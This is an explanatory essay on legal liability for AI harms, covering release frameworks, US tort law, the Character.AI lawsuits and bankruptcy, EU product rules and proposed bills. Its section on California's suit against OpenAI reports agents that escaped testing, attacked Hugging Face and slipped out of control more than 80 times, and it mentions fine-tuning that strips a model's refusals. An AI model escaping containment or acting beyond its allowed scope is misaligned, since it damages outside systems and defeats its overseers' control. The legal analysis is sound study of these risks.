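Tse and colleagues propose basing the type of release on risk. In the *green zone*, the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the *yellow zone*, the developer should restrict or stage the release. In the *red zone*, where the model has crossed a risk threshold in an area such as biological weapons or large-scale manipulation, the developer should suspend the release.

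They recommend setting the thresholds lower for open-weight models, since developers can't use filters or account bans to reduce the risk. A capability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous in a model anyone can download. The thresholds also depend on how well a society can defend itself, so whether a model is acceptable could depend on whether banks catch most fraud that year. Adjusting thresholds this way is sensible but hard to apply, because a model is available for download in countries with very different defences at the same time.

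The fraud would probably not have put the lab's model outside the green zone unless the model could manipulate people on a much larger scale. Like the labs' safety frameworks, the approach is better suited to rare, severe dangers than to ordinary crime.

A US government requirement for staged release might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably doesn't protect weights themselves, but they consider a government restriction on releasing them a form of prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication that American courts view with particular suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech regardless.

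### What Concordia AI and Z.ai ask of each party

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, was developed jointly by Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that specialises in AI safety. The guidance is voluntary. It matters partly because Z.ai, a Chinese lab, helped write down what developers should do.

The developer is responsible for most of the work, which comes before release. It should filter dangerous material out of the training data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. It should then attack the weights as an outsider might, and give auditors full access to them. If the training data, tools or type of release has changed materially since an earlier version, the developer should test the affected parts again rather than rely on the earlier results. A model that outperforms the best closed models needs the most intensive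 testing, including an outside audit, while one well behind them needs much less.

The developer should also publish documentation with the weights and watch for misuse afterwards as best it can, for example by looking for altered versions on public sites or studying abuse of a similar model that it offers through an API. It should periodically check whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

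Fine-tuners, hosting services and deployers each need their own arrangements for managing risk, because the developer's don't come with the model file. Hosting sites and deployers take over the identity checks and monitoring that the developer of a closed model would do itself. The framework covers these arrangements in much less detail than it covers the developer's tests, and it doesn't specify which tests a clinic that fine-tunes a model should run.

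The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence and imposes no duties. Tse and colleagues take two practices for developers from it, giving auditors full access before release and releasing a model to progressively larger groups. They also cite it for the judgement that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, and for the point that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to do harm. Their own framework does not settle this either.

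The gap is most serious when a model is found only after its release to belong in the red zone. Tse and colleagues say that the whole ecosystem must respond, and they suggest shared systems for early warning and incident response, but they don't name anyone to run them. Before publishing the weights, a developer could apply Thompson's idea of naming overseers in advance by stating who will alert the hosting sites, who will keep a list of dangerous variants, and who will pay for both.

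## Who pays when the harm happens downstream?

If the police never find the five criminals behind the bank fraud, the 2,000 people who lost money will want to know whether they can sue anyone else. The parents of the girl who took the wrong dose can sue the pharmacy, but they may wonder whether they can also sue the much richer lab whose model gave the answer. Whether an outsider can make these companies pay depends on *tort law*, the rules for compensating people who suffer harm, which in the United States come mostly from state courts' past decisions. As Lawfare points out, the prospect of judgments and costly settlements also gives AI companies a reason to take more care before anyone is harmed.

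### What the injured person has to prove

Many claims rest on *negligence*. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the harm as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 3% to 1%. The test would prevent $4 million of harm on average, so a lab that skipped it would be negligent by Hand's formula.

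Courts usually judge a particular precaution, not the whole activity. The Institute for Law & AI explains that after a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the benefits of driving an SUV justified the extra danger to everyone else. The institute expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques rather than whether it should have built the model at all. A lab could then win by following the industry's normal practice, even if that practice was poor, but this isn't certain. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most other tugs had none either.

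*Product liability* depends more on what a company sold than on how it behaved. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer is liable however careful its factory was. Software rarely has flaws of that kind because every copy is the same, so people injured by software usually have to argue that its design or warnings were defective. In many American states they must also show that a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care.

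Under *strict liability*, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the standard examples of blasting rock with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The victim still has to prove who caused the harm, and the harm must come from whatever makes the activity dangerous, so the tiger's owner isn't strictly liable to a visitor who trips over its water bowl.

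Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), doubts that courts will hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard without an agreed standard for reasonable AI safety practice.

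### When a stranger commits the crime

Someone else's deliberate crime may break the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm. The main exception is for crimes the company should have foreseen. A hotel that hands out room keys without asking for names can be liable for a burglary, because burglary is what careful handling of keys prevents.

Whether a lab is liable depends largely on how specifically it must have foreseen the harm, since a lab may expect fraud without knowing who will commit it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil considers a broad definition of foreseeability for AI cases, which would help people harmed by a misuse that nobody had described in detail beforehand.

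Foreseeing a crime isn't enough to make the lab negligent. The victims also have to name a reasonable precaution that the lab failed to take, and in the fraud example the lab could have done little except withhold the model. Victims of a biological attack might be able to point to the lab's failure to filter its training data.

Litigation over the Grok images will test the same rule. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) discusses St. Clair's lawsuit over deepfake images. Users requested such images, but by January 2026 xAI could hardly have called those requests unforeseeable.

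### Google as the maker of a component

Courts traditionally treated suicide much like a stranger's crime, as a free act that broke the chain of causation. This made Megan Garcia's lawsuit hard to bring. Her son Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that let people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 she sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, and Google.

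Although Google did not run the app, Garcia alleged that it had supplied computing power and helped Character.AI build its product. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and she alleged that the technology behind the app came from their work there. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the founders returned to Google in a $2.7 billion deal weeks before Garcia sued.

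In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

She also allowed the claim against Google as the maker of a component. The maker of a part can be liable if the part itself is defective, or if it took a substantial role in fitting a part into a product and the combination turned out to be defective. Garcia had alleged enough to proceed on the second ground. (A claim that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing survived as well.)

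The ruling has limited bearing on an ordinary lab. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the court did not find that Google had done any of this. Google's alleged ties to Character.AI were also far closer than a lab's ties to a travel firm that signs up for its API. If the lab played no part in designing the booking assistant, a stranded traveller would have to show that the model itself was defective.

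Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five lawsuits, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and Google joined the settlement. As a result, no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the May 2025 ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

### What a bankrupt company can pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

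Character.ai's bankruptcy auction produced two winning bids. A company called Smirks and Pangs offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

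The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the new owner can run the same app without taking on the old lawsuits. Families with claims will generally have to be paid from the sale money, after secured lenders and the cost of the bankruptcy. The same may apply to a family that settled but hadn't received its money by October. If $30 million were left for $150 million of claims, for example, a family owed $3 million would get $600,000, though insurance might add to that.

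Families won one small point when the company dropped a clause from the sale rules that would have treated a creditor's failure to object as consent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. The judge indicated that he would overrule the other objections, which 40 states and the District of Columbia had backed. Parents who don't discover until next year what a chatbot told their child may still find little left to claim.

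When a company goes bankrupt, most lawsuits against it are paused, but claimants can usually still pursue other defendants. This makes a solvent company further up the chain very valuable to them. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the two founders as well as the company, and Garcia also sued Google.

Even then, how much the family collects depends on how the state divides damages among defendants. Say a jury awards a family $10 million and assigns 80% of the fault to the bankrupt app company and 20% to its supplier. In states where each defendant can owe the full amount, the supplier may have to pay all $10 million. Florida mostly makes each defendant pay only its own share, so the supplier would pay $2 million there. If the bankrupt company paid 20 cents on the dollar, the family would get another $1.6 million, for a total of $3.6 million.

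Bot Mutiny reports that Character.AI had also moved from developing its own models to further training open-weight ones, to save money. If a chatbot built that way harmed someone, the developer of the original model might have done nothing more than publish its weights. That developer would have had no part in designing the app, whereas the component claim against Google depended on Google having taken part in the design.

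### A developer with nobody else to blame

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

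No customer or fine-tuner was involved. Bonta alleges that OpenAI left out or removed protections during its experiments, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Foreseeability usually decides whether a developer is responsible for someone else's crime, but here the question is whether OpenAI could have foreseen what its own software would do.

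Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI would be using that defence if it replied that the agents acted by themselves. The statute refers to harm to "the plaintiff", so a judge may have to decide how it applies to a lawsuit brought by the state.

The statute doesn't affect other defences, so a company can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that another party was at fault. In a Californian court, the pharmacy couldn't argue that the model had recommended the dose autonomously, but it could blame the software firm's fine-tuning. The statute therefore makes the most difference when there is no other party in the chain.

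Bonta relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on *public nuisance*, an old claim against conduct that endangers the community at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Such an order could make future tests safer, but it wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, which would normally have to bring its own claim for its losses.

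An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified, and listed the safeguards and reports it had produced since July. Common practice did not protect the tugboat owners from liability in 1932. But if every lab struggles to contain its agents, OpenAI can argue more strongly that nobody yet knew a reliable way to do it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI could have watched its tests more closely and didn't follow its own policies. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

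### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers long disputed whether software counted as a product. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a person's own device or on someone else's servers.

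The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, allowing for uses the maker could reasonably foresee.

If the pharmacy launches its app in France in January 2027 and sells it under its own name, it counts as the manufacturer. The lab and the software firm can also be liable if the model is a defective component that the pharmacy built into the app with their agreement. The family can demand the full amount from any liable company, and no contract term can remove that right.

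The software firm may also be liable as a manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, takes on the manufacturer's liability. Where no product-safety law sets a different standard, a change can be substantial if it wasn't in the original risk assessment, alters the product's performance or purpose, and creates or increases a danger. Computing power is not part of that test, so a fine-tuner that weakened a model's refusals with a few hundred examples could be liable as a manufacturer even if it used far less computing power than the one-third threshold that would make it a provider under the AI Act.

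The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. The family might reply that the model was defective from the start if a little harmless training could remove its refusals. Courts haven't decided this question, which matters a great deal to labs that publish weights.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers had published the model, the family couldn't use the directive to claim against them. The family could still claim against the pharmacy, which is liable for defects in any free software it builds into its product. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service would have more trouble calling the release non-commercial, even if the download costs nothing.

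Under the directive, a third party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. If a criminal harms a patient by exploiting a security flaw in a medical device, the patient can still claim full compensation from the maker. The directive wouldn't help the victims of the bank fraud, though, because they lost only money, and it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. An applicant unfairly rejected by a screening tool can't use it either.

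Proving a claim is easier than it used to be. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The European Commission proposed similar help for fault-based claims in a separate AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, according to AI Standard of Care's *EU AI Act Liability*. A European fraud victim therefore has to rely on national negligence law.

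### What Americans have proposed

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm. The Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few labs hold the evidence, and that labs use contracts to shift liability onto small firms that can't test or fix the model. The bill would void contracts that require others to indemnify the developer. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, limits the rule to those who "develop and release the most powerful AI systems". The girl's family would get nothing under the bill, because one child's illness doesn't count as catastrophic harm.

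A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Porcaro (2026) made a similar argument in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. The attack did little damage to data, but he thought worse attacks were easy to imagine.

In Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. This rule would fit the Hugging Face attack well but the bank fraud badly, because in the fraud the model did exactly what the criminals asked. The draft has one Republican backer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

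The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, was closer to ordinary product law. It would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also treat a deployer as the developer if the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

California nearly adopted a more exact rule about fine-tuning in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against mass casualties and similarly severe harm. A fine-tuned copy would have counted as a derivative of the developer's model unless the fine-tuner used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million, in which case it would have counted as a new model with the fine-tuner as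 its developer.

A firm that spent $200,000 stripping out a model's refusals would have stayed far below those limits, so the original developer would have had to plan for what that firm might do. The EU's one-third test sets a similar threshold for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no comparable rule for outsiders' copies.

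### Placing the cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a way to choose between such rules. He thought accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to place the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it for the least money.

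The party held liable doesn't have to prevent every accident. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* takes the case of a railway whose trains start fires. If the railway has to pay for the fires, it will prevent those that are cheap to prevent, pay for the rest and pass some of the cost on in its prices. If the fires destroy more than the trains are worth, the railway will close, whereas a ban would stop the trains even if they were worth more than the damage.

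Suppose a lab's model has a fault that causes an average of $80,000 of harm at each company that uses it. The lab can fix the model for $1 million, or each company can build a $50,000 filter that works just as well.

| Invented figures | 100 customers | 10 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if nobody acts | $8 million | $800,000 |
| One fix by the developer | $1 million | $1 million |
| A filter at every customer | $5 million | $500,000 |
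| Cheapest avoider | Developer | Customers |

With 100 customers, the developer should pay for the harm, because it can fix the problem for $1 million and will do so to avoid paying $8 million. If the law made the customers pay instead, each would spend $50,000 to avoid $80,000 of harm, for a total of $5 million.

With 10 customers, the answer reverses. If the customers are liable, they spend $500,000 on filters. If the developer is liable, it won't spend $1 million to avoid $800,000 of harm, so it will let the harm happen and pay for it, unless it thinks of paying for its customers' filters. The two fixes cost the same at 20 customers.

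The answer can also change even if the number of customers stays the same. Suppose the lab's fix makes the model refuse some questions that toxicologists and nurses need to ask, and those lost answers are worth $6 million. The fix then costs $7 million in total, so the 100 separate filters are cheaper.

In principle the companies could reach the cheaper result by bargaining, whatever the law. A hundred customers could each give the lab $10,000 to fix the model. But each would prefer the others to pay, and a small company isn't in a position to organise the other 99.

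By this argument, the lab should pay when a hosted model's safeguards fail in the same way for everyone, and the pharmacy should pay when it lets the app recommend doses without a pharmacist. Bonta argues similarly that internet users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. Isolating one company's tests should cost much less than defending every server those tests might reach.

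Liability is harder to assign for open-weight models, because the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost may be the developer before release and a hosting site or a bank afterwards. Preventing some harms also takes precautions from two parties at once. If the lab had to pay for every wrong dose a pharmacy gave while using its model, the pharmacy would have less reason to employ pharmacists. Negligence handles these cases better than strict liability on the lab alone, because a court can find both parties careless.

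Making the right party liable also achieves little if that party can't pay. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* warns that a catastrophe could bankrupt the companies responsible and exceed any plausible insurance. Suppose a lab worth $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The lab can't lose more than it's worth, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $100 million on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent $200 million of expected harm.

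Weil proposes higher damages for the small accidents that come before a large one. If the same weakness has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident, $1.5 billion in punitive damages for that accident would add $150 million to the lab's average loss and close the gap. Courts normally award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would allow them without either. Few judges would be comfortable ordering a company to pay $1.5 billion for an accident that hurt almost nobody, and they would have to rely on an estimate of a disaster that hasn't happened.

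### Free downloads, rivals and small firms

Strict liability is hardest on developers who release their models openly. A railway can raise its fares to pay for the fires it causes, but a developer that gives its weights away has no such income, and most of the benefit goes to people who never pay it. Ramakrishnan, in an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends negligence partly for this reason. Under negligence, a court deciding what care was reasonable can consider a risky activity's value to others, which is not a factor under strict liability. The EU's exemption protects volunteers from this burden, but does not protect Meta or Alibaba.

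Critics also doubt the comparison with dynamite. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should*, a forum post against strict liability, argues that the case for it often rests on faulty analogies. Someone who sets off an explosive chooses the time and place, whereas a lab can't guarantee how its model will behave in someone else's product. This is a fair objection to making the lab pay for whatever a customer does, but it is weaker when the lab runs the model itself, as OpenAI did in July.

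Some people would leave more of this to contracts. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* raises that possibility and also asks what should happen if an AI sales agent defames another business while trying to win a customer. Contracts alone can't deal with that case, because the defamed business never signed one.

A liability law's effect on competition depends on which companies it holds liable. A large lab can insure itself or pay a judgment out of revenue, while a new rival may be unable to get insurance, so heavy liability for every developer could leave only a few in the market. The Future of Life Institute's bill partly avoids this by covering only the most powerful systems. But protecting developers doesn't necessarily help small companies, because the cost then tends to fall on the developers' customers, many of which are even smaller.

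Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover damages from that firm. The injured person can still sue either company, so the agreement helps the small firm only while the manufacturer can pay.
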